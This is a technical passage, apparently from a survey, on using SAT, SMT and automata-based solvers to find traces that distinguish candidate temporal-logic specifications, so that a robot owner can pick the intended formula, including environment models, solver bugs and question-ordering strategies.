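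For finite traces and the operators in the table, adding each new step at the front is a simple way to avoid this problem. No condition in the table refers to earlier steps, so the conditions for the existing steps stay valid. Only the requirement that A be true and B false moves to the new first step. In the example, the failure at length 2 yields the clause ¬a ∨ b for the first of the two steps, which is the fact that the argument for length 3 started from.

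### When failure proves equivalence

F d and d ∨ X d ∨ X X d, which requires a delivery within the first three steps, agree on every trace of one, two or three steps. They first differ on the four-step trace ∅; ∅; ∅; {d}. A program that stopped searching after length 3 and treated them as equivalent would drop one without asking the owner, possibly the one the owner meant.

A completeness threshold is a length such that if no solution exists up to it, none exists at any length. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues prove that, for an LTL formula on a system, the number of states of the system times 2 to the power of the formula's size is a completeness threshold. With two propositions and no restrictions on the steps, the system has four states, and B ∧ ¬A has 15 symbols, so the threshold is 4 × 2¹⁵ = 131,072. This is far higher than necessary, because the product automaton of A and B has only five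 reachable pairs. A shortest path to a disagreement never visits a pair twice, so any disagreement on finite traces appears within four steps, but a program that has already built the product to find this bound no longer needs the SAT solver.

There is probably no general formula for a small threshold. According to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), bounding the trace length lowers the complexity of LTLf satisfiability from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues make a corresponding argument for LTL model checking: if a bound polynomial in the size of the system and the formula were always enough, PSPACE would equal NP, which hardly anyone expects. In their own experiments, they had no threshold for the correct version of the mutual-exclusion circuit, so they could only show that it has no counterexample of length 5 or 10.

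Some solvers prove that no trace exists by generalizing from each failure. CDLSC, the algorithm in *SAT-based Explicit Satisfiability Checking* (2018), searches through sets of requirements that the rest of a finite trace must meet. When a set cannot be met in a single final step, the SAT solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a part of the set that is contradictory on its own. CDLSC then rules out every set that contains this part.

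In the search for B ∧ ¬A, one such part consists of ¬p U d ("a delivery must still come") and G ¬d ("no delivery from here on"). The trace cannot end while both are open, and any further step leaves both open. CDLSC detects this pattern in general by checking whether every set that cannot finish within i steps also cannot finish within i + 1. If so, none of them ever will. CDLSC makes several SAT calls per length where bounded model checking makes one, but on average it was about four times as fast as the next best method for LTLf satisfiability.

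For model checking over infinite traces, Biere, Heljanko and colleagues added a termination check to their encoding so that it too could prove properties. The SAT encodings were very good at finding errors, but BDD-based methods still tended to do better at proving complex properties. A query loop could reasonably use SAT to search for distinguishing traces and BDDs to prove equivalence, since most early comparisons end in a trace and only equivalent pairs need a proof.

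### Counts, positions and signals

With an SMT solver, a specification can count parcels, which none of the five candidate formulas for the delivery robot did. Let cᵢ be the number of parcels on board after step i. It starts at zero, goes up by one with each pickup and down by one with each delivery, and must never be negative. Let C be the requirement that cᵢ is 0 at the last step, so that everything picked up is delivered. As before, the robot cannot pick up and deliver in the same step.

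The program queries the solver for a trace that satisfies C and violates B. Traces of length 1 to 3 have room for at most one pickup with its delivery, and such traces satisfy B. At length 4 there can be two of each, in the order {p}; {d}; {p}; {d} or {p}; {p}; {d}; {d}. The first satisfies B, so the solver returns the second. The loop over the original five formulas never showed the owner this trace.

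True/false variables are enough when the numbers have a small range. Gavran and colleagues describe LtlTalk's grid world with integers for positions and for the items on each tile, but compile these facts into propositions. Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces*, point out that when numbers have no limit, a formula may be satisfied by an infinite trace but not by any lasso. The formula G(v′ > v), where v′ is the value of v at the next step, requires v to increase at every step. Since v never returns to an earlier value, no trace that satisfies the formula can repeat a state, as a lasso must. A search for lassos would keep raising the bound without finding one.

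Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities over time and attaches time intervals to the operators. G[0,120] means "at every time from 0 to 120", and F[0,10] means "at some time within the next 10 units". The translation works as before, with a real-valued variable for each signal at each time. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSAT*, present a solver for the version of STL in which time advances in whole units. Its example is an irrigation controller with a water flow f, and one of the requirements is

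G[0,120](f ≥ 50 → F[0,10] G[0,30](f < 5)).

STLSAT found in under a second that two requirements on water flow contradict each other. The first requires that whenever the flow reaches 50, it drops below 5 within 10 time units and then stays there for another 30. The second requires that, from every time between 0 and 100, the flow reaches 50 at some point in the following 10 to 40 units. After the flow first reaches 50, there must be 31 consecutive readings below 5, and the window from 10 to 40 contains exactly 31 readings. For some starting time, every reading in the window is therefore below 5.

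Suppose an engineer is unsure whether the dry period should last 30 units or 29. A solver can separate the two versions with a signal whose flow is 50 at time 0, 0 from time 1 to time 30, and 5 from then on. The version with 29 accepts this signal, and the version with 30 rejects it because the reading at time 31 comes one unit too early. Every signal that separates the two contains a dry period of exactly 30 readings, so no other witness would make the difference larger. An engineer looking at a plot would probably not notice the difference and might not care about it.

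An advantage of bounded intervals is that they give a completeness threshold. No reading after time 120 + 10 + 30 = 160 can affect the irrigation requirement above, so a search up to that time is conclusive. Satisfiability for this kind of STL is still EXPSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because a very long interval can take only a few digits to write.

### Checking the solver's answer

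When a solver returns a trace, a program can check it without trusting the solver. The program evaluates both formulas on the trace from the last step back to the first, filling in a table like the one for {p}; {p}; {d}. This takes time proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formulas. If the values at step 0 differ, the trace distinguishes the formulas. This check would also have exposed the circular loop encoding, because the trace that repeats {p} forever fails it.

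The answer "no such trace" comes with nothing comparable to evaluate, so a wrong one can remove a formula unnoticed.

STLTree, an earlier STL solver that two of STLSAT's authors helped develop, shows how such errors arise. It saved time by skipping intervals in which nothing seemed to change. Zamponi and colleagues give a formula that requires x to be negative from time 3 to time 5. It also requires that, at every time from 0 to 5, x is non-negative either then or two units later. Since x is negative at time 3, it would have to be non-negative at time 5, which contradicts the first requirement. STLTree jumped from time 3 to time 5 and wrongly moved the obligation for time 5 to time 7. It then accepted the formula and produced a signal that does not satisfy it.

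Evaluating that signal would have revealed the mistake. But the same rule could also make STLTree reject formulas that have a solution, and then there is no signal to evaluate. For STLSAT, Zamponi and colleagues proved the replacement rule correct and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, with help from an OpenAI model. The proof covers only the rule, so the program that implements it could still contain errors.

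Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *SpecBCFuzz*, looked for such errors by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. They ran 21 configurations of four LTL solvers on the same formulas and compared the answers. If a solver disagreed with the majority, they ran it another 100 times on that formula, and they later confirmed the wrong answers on simplified versions. They found bugs in 18 of the 21 configurations:

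| Solver | Wrong answers | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| NuSMV, bounded model checking | none | crashes, some of them only on some runs |
| NuSMV, BDDs | none | none |
| BLACK | none | crashes, and no answer within 24 hours |
| Aalta | 78 formulas in each of two versions | crashes, no answer within 24 hours, and different answers on different runs |
| PLTL, BDDs | 75 formulas | none |
| PLTL, two older versions | none | no answer within 24 hours |

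Wrong answers were much rarer than crashes, which accounted for most of the 368,716 formulas that triggered a bug. Over 300,000 of these formulas hit a single parsing error in an old version of BLACK. A crash only delays the query loop, as long as the program does not treat it as "no trace". The wrong answers from PLTL's BDD version are more worrying because they affected formulas as simple as G ¬f, which a program has to solve when it compares "true" with F f.

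A standard collection of 3,723 test formulas revealed none of these bugs. Carvalho and colleagues found them by starting from consistent sets of requirements and adding a condition under which the requirements clash. In one example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and must stop when there is methane, and the added condition is that both happen at once. They then generated many small variations, so that whether a formula had a solution often depended on a few rare traces. Queries late in a loop also tend to depend on rare traces, since the remaining candidates agree on almost everything. Even A ∧ ¬B has just one solution of length 3 once simultaneous actions are ruled out.

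Before a program drops a formula as equivalent to another, it can therefore check the equivalence with a second solver that uses a different method. STLSAT already contains three such methods and can run them in parallel, although it does this for speed. An unsatisfiable core makes the second check easier because it is often much smaller than the original problem. BLACK returns such a core when it finds a contradiction. *LTLGuard* (2026), a tool that uses small language models to translate English requirements into LTL, relies on BLACK for these cores.

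Many SAT solvers can output a proof of their result that a much simpler program can check. The proof covers only the clauses the solver received, so even when it is valid, the two formulas can still differ if the translation into clauses was wrong or the bound was too low.

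## Choosing which formulas to compare and what the answers prove

A program can compare ten pairs of formulas if it has five candidates, and more than twelve trillion if it has five million. Which pair it chooses affects how many questions the person has to answer. How the program stores the candidates affects which pairs it can choose and whether the candidates include the intended formula.

### Storing the candidates

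The simplest store is a short list of formulas that the program fixes before the first question. For LtlTalk, Gavran and colleagues use an SMT solver with soft constraints to find a set number of formulas that fit the demonstration. The soft constraints favour propositions and operators that match words in the English command, and a separate objective favours small formulas. After each solution, LtlTalk blocks that formula and runs the solver again, ranking the candidates in the order the solver finds them. It blocks only the formula as written, so the list can contain equivalent formulas, such as F p and (F p) U p.

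*Formal Dialogue Model for Language Grounding Error Recovery*, by Danas, Nelson and colleagues, takes its candidate formulas from a neural network that translates English commands into LTL. The network's top translation was correct for 78–80% of the test commands, and its top ten included the correct formula for 98–99%. For the other 1–2%, no question can identify the correct formula, because the program never adds a formula to the list.

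Roy and Huang instead enumerate every formula up to a given size and nesting depth, building larger formulas from smaller ones, and keep those that agree with the labels as the version space. After each answer, the program only has to filter this set. But it also has to store smaller formulas that don't fit, because larger formulas built from them might. For example, d is false at step 0 of the demonstration {p}; {d}, but F d fits. With three propositions and a size limit of 8, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas. With a limit of 9, one run generated 31.4 million and needed 3.4 GB of memory.

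The program can avoid this list by describing the candidates with a SAT formula. Bounded model checking gives the solver two formulas and searches for a trace. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, do the reverse: they give the solver the labelled traces, and it searches for a formula. A formula of size n has n numbered nodes, one for each subformula, and the encoding uses these variables:

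- x records which proposition or operator each node carries.
- l and r record which nodes are its left and right operands. Operands always have lower numbers than the node itself.
- y records whether the subformula at a node is true at a given step of a given example.

A = G(p → F d) has size 5. Node 1 can be p, node 2 can be d, node 3 can be F applied to node 2, node 4 can be the arrow from node 1 to node 3, and node 5 can be G applied to node 4. The clauses for y give each operator its usual meaning, as in bounded model checking, but they depend on x. For example, the conditions for F apply to node 3 only if x assigns F to node 3. Two more conditions make the top node true at step 0 of every acceptable example and false at step 0 of every unacceptable one. The solutions are then exactly the consistent formulas of size n, so a program that tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on finds a smallest one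 first.

Neider and Gavran's encoding uses lassos as examples, and Roy and Huang adapt it to finite traces. The encoding saves memory, but each formula has several solutions because its nodes can be numbered in different orders. The nodes of A can be numbered in three ways, since d has to come before F d but p can come before, between or after them. When a rival turns out to be equivalent to the current formula, the program has to block every numbering of the rival, and larger formulas have many more. With a size limit of 9, this version needed only 0.6 GB, but just two of eight runs finished within ten minutes. All eight had already found the right formula, and the six unfinished runs were still blocking copies of equivalent formulas.

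### How many answers it takes

Suppose the robot's owner has a deadline in mind, and there are eight candidates, D1 to D8, where Dk requires a delivery within the first k steps. The program shows a trace whose first delivery comes at the fifth step. D5 to D8 accept it and D1 to D4 reject it, so either answer removes four candidates. The second question can remove two of the remaining four, and the third can leave just one. No method can guarantee finding the right candidate with fewer than three answers, because two yes-or-no answers have only four possible outcomes.

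Now suppose the program works its way up from D1, comparing neighbours. Every trace that separates D1 from D2 has its first delivery at the second step, and D3 to D8 accept such a trace as well. An owner who means D8 says yes, which removes only D1. The comparison of D2 with D3 removes only D2, and so on, so the owner has to answer seven questions. (An owner who means D1 would be done after one.)

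Some sets of candidates can't be split evenly. Suppose each of the eight candidates requires the first delivery at a different step, from the first to the eighth. A trace has only one first delivery, so at most one candidate accepts it, and each "no" removes at most one candidate. In the worst case, the owner has to answer seven questions, whatever order the program chooses.

### Orders of comparison

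LtlTalk always compares the two best-ranked candidates that remain. Roy and Huang's program keeps one current formula, at first a smallest consistent one, and compares it with its rivals. If an answer refutes the current formula, the rival takes its place. They tested several orders for the rivals:

- Smallest first.
- Closest first. The program measures distance as the share of 200 random traces on which the rival and the current formula disagree.
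- Farthest first, by the same measure.
- Most even split. For each rival, the program takes the first short trace that separates it from the current formula and counts how many of the candidates accept this trace. If n out of N accept it, the imbalance is |2n − N|, and the rival with the smallest imbalance comes first.

Three of the original five delivery candidates accept {p}; {p}; {d}, which gives an imbalance of |6 − 5| = 1. Four of them accept {p}; ∅; {d}, which gives |8 − 5| = 3. The program would therefore choose to ask about the first trace, which has two pickups in a row.

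With closest first, the first rivals compared are often the current formula written differently. Comparing these produces no questions for the owner, so a program that stops early may miss the target. Roy and Huang also tested a rule that checks only the top three rivals and stops if none of them leads to a question. With closest first, this rule missed the target in more than a third of the runs on unrestricted traces. If the program goes through all the rivals, the order can affect only the time and the number of questions, and in their experiments it hardly changed the number of questions.

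An even split treats all formulas as equally likely. That is a poor assumption for an enumerated version space, which contains many formulas nobody would intend and many copies of the same requirement. If there is good evidence that D8 has a 90% chance of being right, the program should compare D7 with D8 first. Only D8 accepts a first delivery at the eighth step, so the owner will say yes nine times out of ten, which ends the loop.

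### Separating one candidate from all the others

Danas and colleagues' method, maximal semantic differencing, compares the whole list at once. It extends a technique for finding the cases that two specifications treat differently, such as packets that one firewall policy drops and another accepts. For each candidate in turn, the solver must find a robot trajectory that satisfies it and, using soft constraints, violates as many of the other candidates as possible.

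For the five delivery candidates, this gives the following traces:

| Candidate | Trace | Other candidates that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| F d | {d}; {p} | none |
| A = G(p → F d) | {p, d} | F d |
| G(p → F X d) | {p}; {p}; {d} | F d, A |
| B = G(p → X(¬p U d)) | {p}; ∅; {d} | F d, A, G(p → F X d) |
| G(p → X d) | ∅ | A, G(p → F X d), B |

Only F d has a trace that satisfies no other candidate, because each of the other candidates implies the one above it in the table. An owner who means A would accept four of the five traces, so the program has to ask for a yes or no on each trace instead of asking which one is right.

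Even that may not be enough. For B, the trace ∅ breaks three soft constraints, the same number as {p}; ∅; {d}, so the solver can return ∅ for both of the last two candidates. If it does, the owner's answers won't distinguish B from G(p → X d), and the program will have to compare that pair directly.

### Writing all the questions in advance

Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates*, generate a set of examples such that any two candidate specifications disagree on at least one example. Their method is meant for projects where one expert writes the specifications and another knows what the system should do. The second expert can label the whole set in one sitting, without waiting for a solver between questions. Cunha and Macedo tested the method on candidates written in Alloy, a language for describing objects and their relations, and plan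 to extend the method to temporal logic.

Their faster algorithm starts with all the candidates in one group. A SAT solver finds an example that some of them accept and others reject, which splits the group in two, and the algorithm repeats this for each group that still has more than one member. Before calling the solver again, it checks whether an earlier example from another branch already splits the group.

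The number of examples the algorithm produces depends partly on which one the solver happens to find first. Take the four formulas a ∨ b, ¬b, a, and a → b. If the solver begins with the example where a and b are both false, that example satisfies two formulas and violates the other two. The example where only b is true then splits both pairs, so two examples suffice. If the solver begins with the example where only a is true, that example satisfies three formulas and violates one, and the algorithm ends up with three examples.

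The other algorithm always finds a smallest set. With N candidates, it puts N − 1 blank examples into a single problem and gives each one a switch. Hard constraints require every pair of candidates to disagree on some example that is switched on, and soft constraints favor switching each example off. The running time rises quickly as N grows. The faster algorithm handled every test problem with up to 28 candidates within a minute, but its sets tended to be twice as large.

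Cunha and Macedo prove that the smallest set of examples that distinguishes all N inequivalent candidates has between log₂ N and N − 1 members. The eight deadline candidates need the maximum of seven, because only a trace with its first delivery at the second step separates D1 from D2, only one with its first delivery at the third step separates D2 from D3, and so on. An owner who answers one question at a time needs only three answers for the same candidates, because each answer determines which question to ask next.

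The four extra labels can reveal mistakes. Seven labels can come out in 128 ways, and only eight of these match one of the deadlines. If the expert rejects a first delivery at the third step but accepts one at the fourth, no deadline fits, so either a label is wrong or the right requirement is missing from the list. With three questions chosen one at a time, such a mistake would go unnoticed because every outcome leads to one of the eight deadlines. The same is true of a set with exactly log₂ N examples because, as Cunha and Macedo point out, every possible labelling then matches exactly one candidate.

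### Consistency and identification

Roy and Huang prove that any formula their loop returns agrees with every label the person has given. This follows from how the program deletes candidates, and it holds even if the intended formula was never among them.

Their identification theorem is much stronger. If the intended formula is among the candidates and the program compares its current formula with every rival, the loop ends with a formula equivalent to the intended one. After the initial examples, it needs at most N − 1 questions, where N is the number of candidates, counting equivalent formulas as one.

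Each question separates the current formula from a rival, so either answer removes at least one whole group. Correct answers never remove the group that contains the intended formula, so that formula is still a candidate when the loop stops. The loop stops only when every remaining candidate is equivalent to the current formula, so the current formula is equivalent to the intended one.

The deadline example shows that the loop can need all N − 1 questions. That bound is too large to be useful when the version space has millions of groups, but the loop usually needs far fewer questions. On unrestricted traces, Roy and Huang's program asked an average of about six questions after ten initial examples.

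### Certification by random tests

If the program can't compare all the rivals, it can still test its final formula. It draws P random traces and asks the person to label them. Suppose the formula gives the wrong verdict on more than a fraction ε of the traces that this random process produces. The probability that P independent tests all miss the error is then at most (1 − ε)ᴾ, which is at most e^(−εP). Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ gives

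ε = ln(1/δ)/P.

With δ = 0.05 and P = 60, ε is about 3.0/60, or 5%. So if the formula is wrong on more than 5% of the traces, 60 tests have at least a 95% chance of exposing it. Lowering the 5% to 1% takes 300 tests, which is a lot to ask of a person who has just answered a dozen or so questions. The program must also fix the formula before it draws the tests. If it uses a failed test to correct the formula, the new formula needs new tests.

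Passing the tests doesn't prove that the formula is equivalent to the intended one. If random traces rarely contain two pickups in a row, A will probably pass even though the owner means B. Roy and Huang saw this in simulated environments, where 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas. Those the tests never exposed were wrong on at most about 0.2% of random runs, so the theorem held, but it gave little evidence about whether the formula was right. A solver that compares two formulas finds such rare disagreements directly.

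### What identification assumes

The identification theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The intended formula is in the class that the program searches. In their experiments, Roy and Huang set the size limit to one more than the size of the target, which a program could not do for a real user. Some requirements are outside the class at any size. No LTLf formula can express that the robot delivers everything it picks up, for example, if there is no limit on how many parcels it can carry.
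- The search is exhaustive. Every comparison has to end in a trace or a proof of equivalence, and the program must not skip rivals because it has run out of time or looks only at the top three.
- Every label is correct, since a single wrong one removes the intended formula for good.

A program can break the first assumption by trying to ask fewer questions. Roy and Huang let the person give hints, such as that something required is missing. A wrong hint does no lasting harm if it only changes the order of the rivals, but it can exclude the intended formula if it is used to restrict the candidates.

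The program detects a broken assumption only if the answers rule out every candidate. A few answers can rule out a whole short list, but among millions of formulas, another one will often fit.

### Learners that need equivalence queries

Exhaustive comparison serves the same purpose as an equivalence query, which most earlier learners put to the teacher directly. Few such learners existed for temporal logic. *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (2022), which studies learning from membership queries alone, found hardly any work on active learning of temporal formulas.

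The work it refers to is *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019). The paper's learner uses a SAT solver to find a smallest LTLf formula that fits the examples, then submits it to the teacher in an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it to the examples and solves the problem again. The number of queries is at most exponential in the size of the formula, because each counterexample rules out at least one of the exponentially many formulas of that size. The corresponding bound for learning a DFA with L* is doubly exponential.

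The teacher in their experiments was a program given the target formula. It built automata for "target but not guess" and "guess but not target" and searched them for a trace, so each counterexample distinguished the guess from the target. The teacher could construct these counterexamples only because the target was already written down. Camacho and McIlraith remark that a trace on which two possible formulas disagree would also be informative. A learner can find such a trace without having the target.

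*Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Linard and Tůmová, 2020) describes a method for learning STL formulas by querying a system whose behaviour is unknown. According to Roy and Huang, the learner uses membership and equivalence queries, and judges equivalence by the distance between its formula and the target. Linard and Tůmová showed in experiments that the method converges but did not prove it.

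A later thesis proposal, KTH's *STL Satisfaction Visualization for Temporal Logic Inference*, aimed to add a human expert to this learner. The expert would label plotted signals and could draw new ones. The student would also develop a picture of all the signals that the learned formula allows, so that the expert could judge the formula as a whole. This would be a visual form of equivalence query. The expert would not need to read STL, but would still have to notice anything missing from the picture or wrongly included in it.

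## Restricting traces to what a robot or agent can do

The searches described so far rule out picking up and delivering in the same step, but they let any step follow any other. Suppose the propositions also include "the robot is in room 1" and "the robot is in room 2". A SAT solver treats these as unrelated variables, so it may return a trace that makes both true at once. It may also put the robot at opposite ends of the building in consecutive steps, or have it deliver a parcel it never picked up. Such a trace can separate two formulas, but the owner would have to say whether the robot is allowed to do something it can't do.

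An environment model rules out traces that the robot or agent cannot produce. It describes the possible states, the actions available in each, and how the actions change the state. The program searches only among the traces that the model allows, which are called feasible traces.

### LtlTalk's world model

For LtlTalk, Gavran and colleagues divide the propositions into fluents, which are facts about the state of the world, and actions. The fluents of the grid world record the walls, the wet and dry tiles, the items on each tile, the robot's position and what it carries. The robot can move one tile in any of four directions or pick up items. Three LTL formulas determine which traces are feasible:

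- The fluent constraint lists invariants, conditions that every state must meet. For example, neither the robot nor any item can be on a wall tile.
- The action constraint describes the effects of actions, typically in the form G(φ₁ → X(a → φ₂)). If φ₁ is true at one step and the robot performs action a to reach the next, then φ₂ is true there. A robot that moves right from (6, 4) is then at (7, 4), and (7, 4) is not a wall. This constraint also requires exactly one action per step.
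- The initial constraint describes the world at the start.

Because the constraints are ordinary LTL formulas, the solver can handle them the same way as the candidates. It searches for a trace that satisfies the constraints and exactly one of the two candidates, while keeping the trace short and the world simple.

If p and d are actions, the one-action rule excludes {p, d} without a special clause. It also means that the robot must be performing another action, such as moving, in the middle step of {p}; ∅; {d}.

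The rule for moving right puts the robot at (7, 4), but it doesn't require the robot to leave (6, 4), or a red item elsewhere on the grid to stay where it was. A solver could therefore separate the formulas with a trace in which the robot is in both cells or the item has moved. To prevent this, the model also has to give the robot exactly one position and keep everything else the same unless an action changes it. Researchers in AI planning call the difficulty of specifying what actions leave unchanged the frame problem.

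When LtlTalk prepares a question, the solver chooses both the initial world and the robot's behaviour. For example, to separate "one red item" from "every red item" at (7, 4), it needs a world with at least two red items on that tile, because the two tasks are the same if there is only one.

### Searching the environment and the formulas together

Roy and Huang instead extend their progression search. They describe the environment as a finite labelled transition system, which lists the states, the propositions true in each, and the actions that lead from one state to another. The search runs over triples of an environment state and what remains of each of the two formulas. From each triple, it follows only the transitions the environment allows, whereas the unrestricted search tries every possible step.

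Suppose the delivery robot has room for just one parcel. It can pick up only when empty and deliver only when loaded, and it can move at any time. Comparing A = G(p → F d) with B = G(p → X(¬p U d)), and using the state names from their automata, the search finds two triples:

| Robot, A, B | Move (∅) | Pick up ({p}) | Deliver ({d}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, clear, clear | no change | loaded, owed, owed | impossible |
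| loaded, owed, owed | no change | impossible | empty, clear, clear |

Both formulas accept in the top row and both reject in the bottom row, so no feasible trace separates them. If the robot can carry two parcels, it can make a second pickup after the first, which leads to "two parcels, owed, broken". A delivery then leads to "one parcel, clear, broken", where only A accepts, and the search returns {p}; {p}; {d}.

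There are finitely many triples, so a full search either finds a feasible distinguishing trace or shows that none exists. But their program stops after 30 actions, and if it hasn't found a trace by then, it leaves the comparison undecided and skips the rival. The limit didn't change any final formula in their experiments, but feasible traces can be long because an agent has to walk to wherever the difference shows. For some deliberately wrong hints they tested in these environments, the only traces that exposed the mistake had 14 to 26 steps.

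### Equivalence relative to an environment

Write L(φ) for the set of traces that satisfy φ, and L(E) for the set of traces that are feasible in an environment E. Roy and Huang call φ and ψ equivalent relative to E, written φ ≡_E ψ, if

L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅,

where △ collects the traces that belong to exactly one of the two sets. In other words, the formulas may disagree, but only on traces that can't happen in E.

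Roy and Huang's Theorem 2 adapts the identification theorem to this notion. Suppose the intended formula is among the candidates, every answer is correct, and the search finds a feasible trace for every pair of candidates that are not equivalent relative to E. Then the loop ends with a formula equivalent to the intended one relative to E. After the initial examples, it needs at most N_E − 1 questions, where N_E is the number of groups when candidates equivalent relative to E are grouped together. The earlier proof still works because formulas in the same group have the same verdict on every trace the person can see.

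For the one-parcel robot, the five original candidates form three groups. A, B and G(p → F X d) all require a delivery after each pickup, and they agree on every trace the robot can produce. F d and G(p → X d) are each in a group of their own. The owner therefore has to answer at most two questions, compared with the general maximum of four for five candidates.

The theorem depends on a complete search. A program that only samples feasible traces may miss a disagreement between two formulas, so finding none doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

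One of Roy and Huang's test environments is Taxi, a standard grid task in which a taxi fetches a passenger and drives them to a destination. Let p mean that the passenger is in the taxi, and g that the passenger has reached the goal. The trace ∅; {g} satisfies F g ("reach the goal") but not F(p ∧ F g) ("pick up, then reach the goal"). But the passenger can reach the goal only by taxi, so the two formulas agree on every feasible trace.

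Such coincidences are common. In the four test environments, the learner found about 310 rivals per run that were equivalent to its current formula, compared with about 14 on unrestricted traces, though the two settings used different target formulas. Some coincidences arise because the agent has a fixed starting point. In the Office world, a grid of rooms with a coffee machine, a mail room and plants, the agent always starts on an unmarked tile, so a formula that requires it to start at the coffee machine is equivalent to "false".

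An environment can also make one formula imply another. Danas and colleagues consider the command "avoid room 1 until you go to landmark 1". The correct translation is ¬room1 U landmark1, and a wrong one is ¬landmark1 U room1. They described the robot's grid in Alloy and ran three searches. Alloy found a trace that satisfies both formulas and one that satisfies only the wrong formula, but none that satisfies only the correct one.

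This is because landmark 1 is in room 1. A robot that reaches the landmark without having been in the room must enter the room at that same step, and it can't have been at the landmark earlier, so it also satisfies the wrong formula. In this building, the wrong formula is equivalent to "eventually enter room 1", even though the command was to avoid that room. A user who means the correct formula can only separate the two by rejecting a trace, such as one in which the robot enters room 1 at the far end from the landmark.

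### When the environment changes

The program asks fewer questions by ignoring differences between formulas that don't matter in the current environment, but those differences may matter in a later one. If the owner of the one-parcel robot buys a model that carries two, A allows the new robot to collect a second parcel before delivering the first, but B doesn't. The program may have chosen either formula, because no trace that was feasible for the old robot distinguished them.

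A preference for short formulas makes some of these failures likely. In Taxi, a learner that starts from a smallest consistent formula will tend to keep F g and discard F(p ∧ F g) as equivalent. In a city with two taxis, the passenger could arrive in the other one, so a taxi following F g could satisfy the formula while parked. In the landmark example, the implication fails if landmark 1 is in the corridor, because a robot can then reach it without entering room 1.

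More informative feedback doesn't remove this limit. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) study reward machines, which are automata that read the propositions at each step and output rewards. They assume that an observer knows how an optimal agent acts in every state after every sequence of propositions, up to a sufficient length. Even then, the observer can narrow the machine down only to the set of machines that produce the same behaviour in that environment. One reason is that the environment may never trigger some of the machine's transitions.

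A program can allow for a change of building by searching a larger model that covers several buildings. If every trace feasible in E is also feasible in the larger model, formulas that are equivalent relative to the larger model are also equivalent relative to E. LtlTalk does this when it chooses an initial world, because its questions can use any arrangement of walls and items that the constraints allow. A larger model leads to more questions, some of them about situations the owner may never meet. It helps only if its worlds differ in the same ways as the real buildings do. For example, if the robot carries one parcel in every world, A and B will still be equivalent even when the solver can rearrange the red items.

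Another option is to ask about the steps directly. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, describe a nurse who tells a robot to get medication from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the patient is in bed, "go to room 1201" adds nothing to "hand it to the patient". If the patient is out in the hallway, a robot that follows the instructions literally will walk past them to the empty room and have to come back. Distill removes the steps that the robot's planner would work out anyway, shows the user the shortened list, and lets them put back any step they care about. The user can therefore choose between two instructions that produce the same trace whenever the patient is in bed. This works for a list of named steps, but a user would find it much harder to compare A with B by reading them.

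### Errors in the model

An environment model can be too loose and allow traces that can't happen, or too tight and exclude traces that can.

If the model allows traces the robot can't produce, the person may notice the mistake. Suppose the model lacks the rule against simultaneous actions, and the program shows {p, d} to an owner who means A. The owner may well say no because the robot can't do this. The program treats this truthful answer as a judgment about what is acceptable and eliminates A, the intended formula, because A accepts the trace.

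An overly restrictive model gives no such sign, because the person never sees the traces it excludes. If the model limits the robot to one parcel when the robot can carry two, the program drops A or B as a duplicate. Testing the final formula on random traces won't reveal the error if those traces come from the same model.

Simplifications that make a model easier to search can have this effect. DoorKey, another of Roy and Huang's environments, is a small grid in which an agent needs a key to open a door. They made the goal absorbing, meaning that no action changes anything once the agent gets there. "Reach the goal" and "be at the goal at the end" are therefore equivalent in the model, although a real robot could leave the goal again. They also left out the action of dropping the key, so "have the key at some point before reaching the goal" is equivalent to "still have the key at the goal".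 These differences don't matter for a benchmark, but the owner of a real robot might care about either one.

In the extreme case, the constraints contradict each other and no trace is feasible. All formulas are then equivalent, and the program finishes without asking any questions. The program can detect this by running the solver on the model alone. Recorded runs of the real robot provide a broader test, since a model that rejects any of them is too restrictive.

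### Rooms, grid cells and continuous motion

Whoever builds the model must also choose how detailed to make it. Danas and colleagues tried a grid of 8 × 8 cells and a coarser model without the cells. The coarser model cut the time to prepare questions about ten formulas from 3–20 seconds to 1–2 seconds. They argue that the cells aren't needed to find distinguishing trajectories.

For some formulas, a trace that is possible in a coarse model is impossible on a detailed grid. One example is the command to avoid room 1 until reaching landmark 1, which is in the middle of that room. The robot can easily satisfy this if the coarse model lets it go straight from the corridor to the landmark. On a grid, it has to cross other cells of the room first, so it can't satisfy the command. Danas and colleagues suggest finding a coarse trajectory first and then turning it into a detailed one, which they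 expect to be faster than searching the grid directly. In this example the second stage would fail, and the program would need another trace or a different verdict on the pair of formulas.

The level of detail also changes the meaning of "next". If each step is a visit to a room, G(p → X d) requires the robot to deliver in the next room it enters after a pickup. If each step is a move of one cell and the customer is ten cells away, the robot can satisfy the same formula only by never picking anything up.

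Real robots move continuously, with limited speed and acceleration. An SMT solver can enforce simple limits of this kind. In the irrigation example, the signal that separated a dry period of 30 time units from one of 29 dropped from a flow of 50 to 0 in one time unit. Suppose the valve can change the flow by at most 20 per time unit. Adding that limit excludes the signal, but the solver can still return one that goes 50, 30, 10, 0, stays at 0 until there have been 30 dry readings, and then rises to 5.

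A robot arm is harder to describe in this way, because the position of its hand depends on all its joint angles through trigonometric functions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, used a bank of simulated motions instead. They asked people which of two motions they preferred, to learn how much each person cares about features such as the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop. For each of two simulated scenes, they generated 50,000 motions by taking 5,000 random pairs of start and end positions and bending the path between each pair in ten random ways. The robot then chose the pair of motions whose comparison was expected to be most informative.

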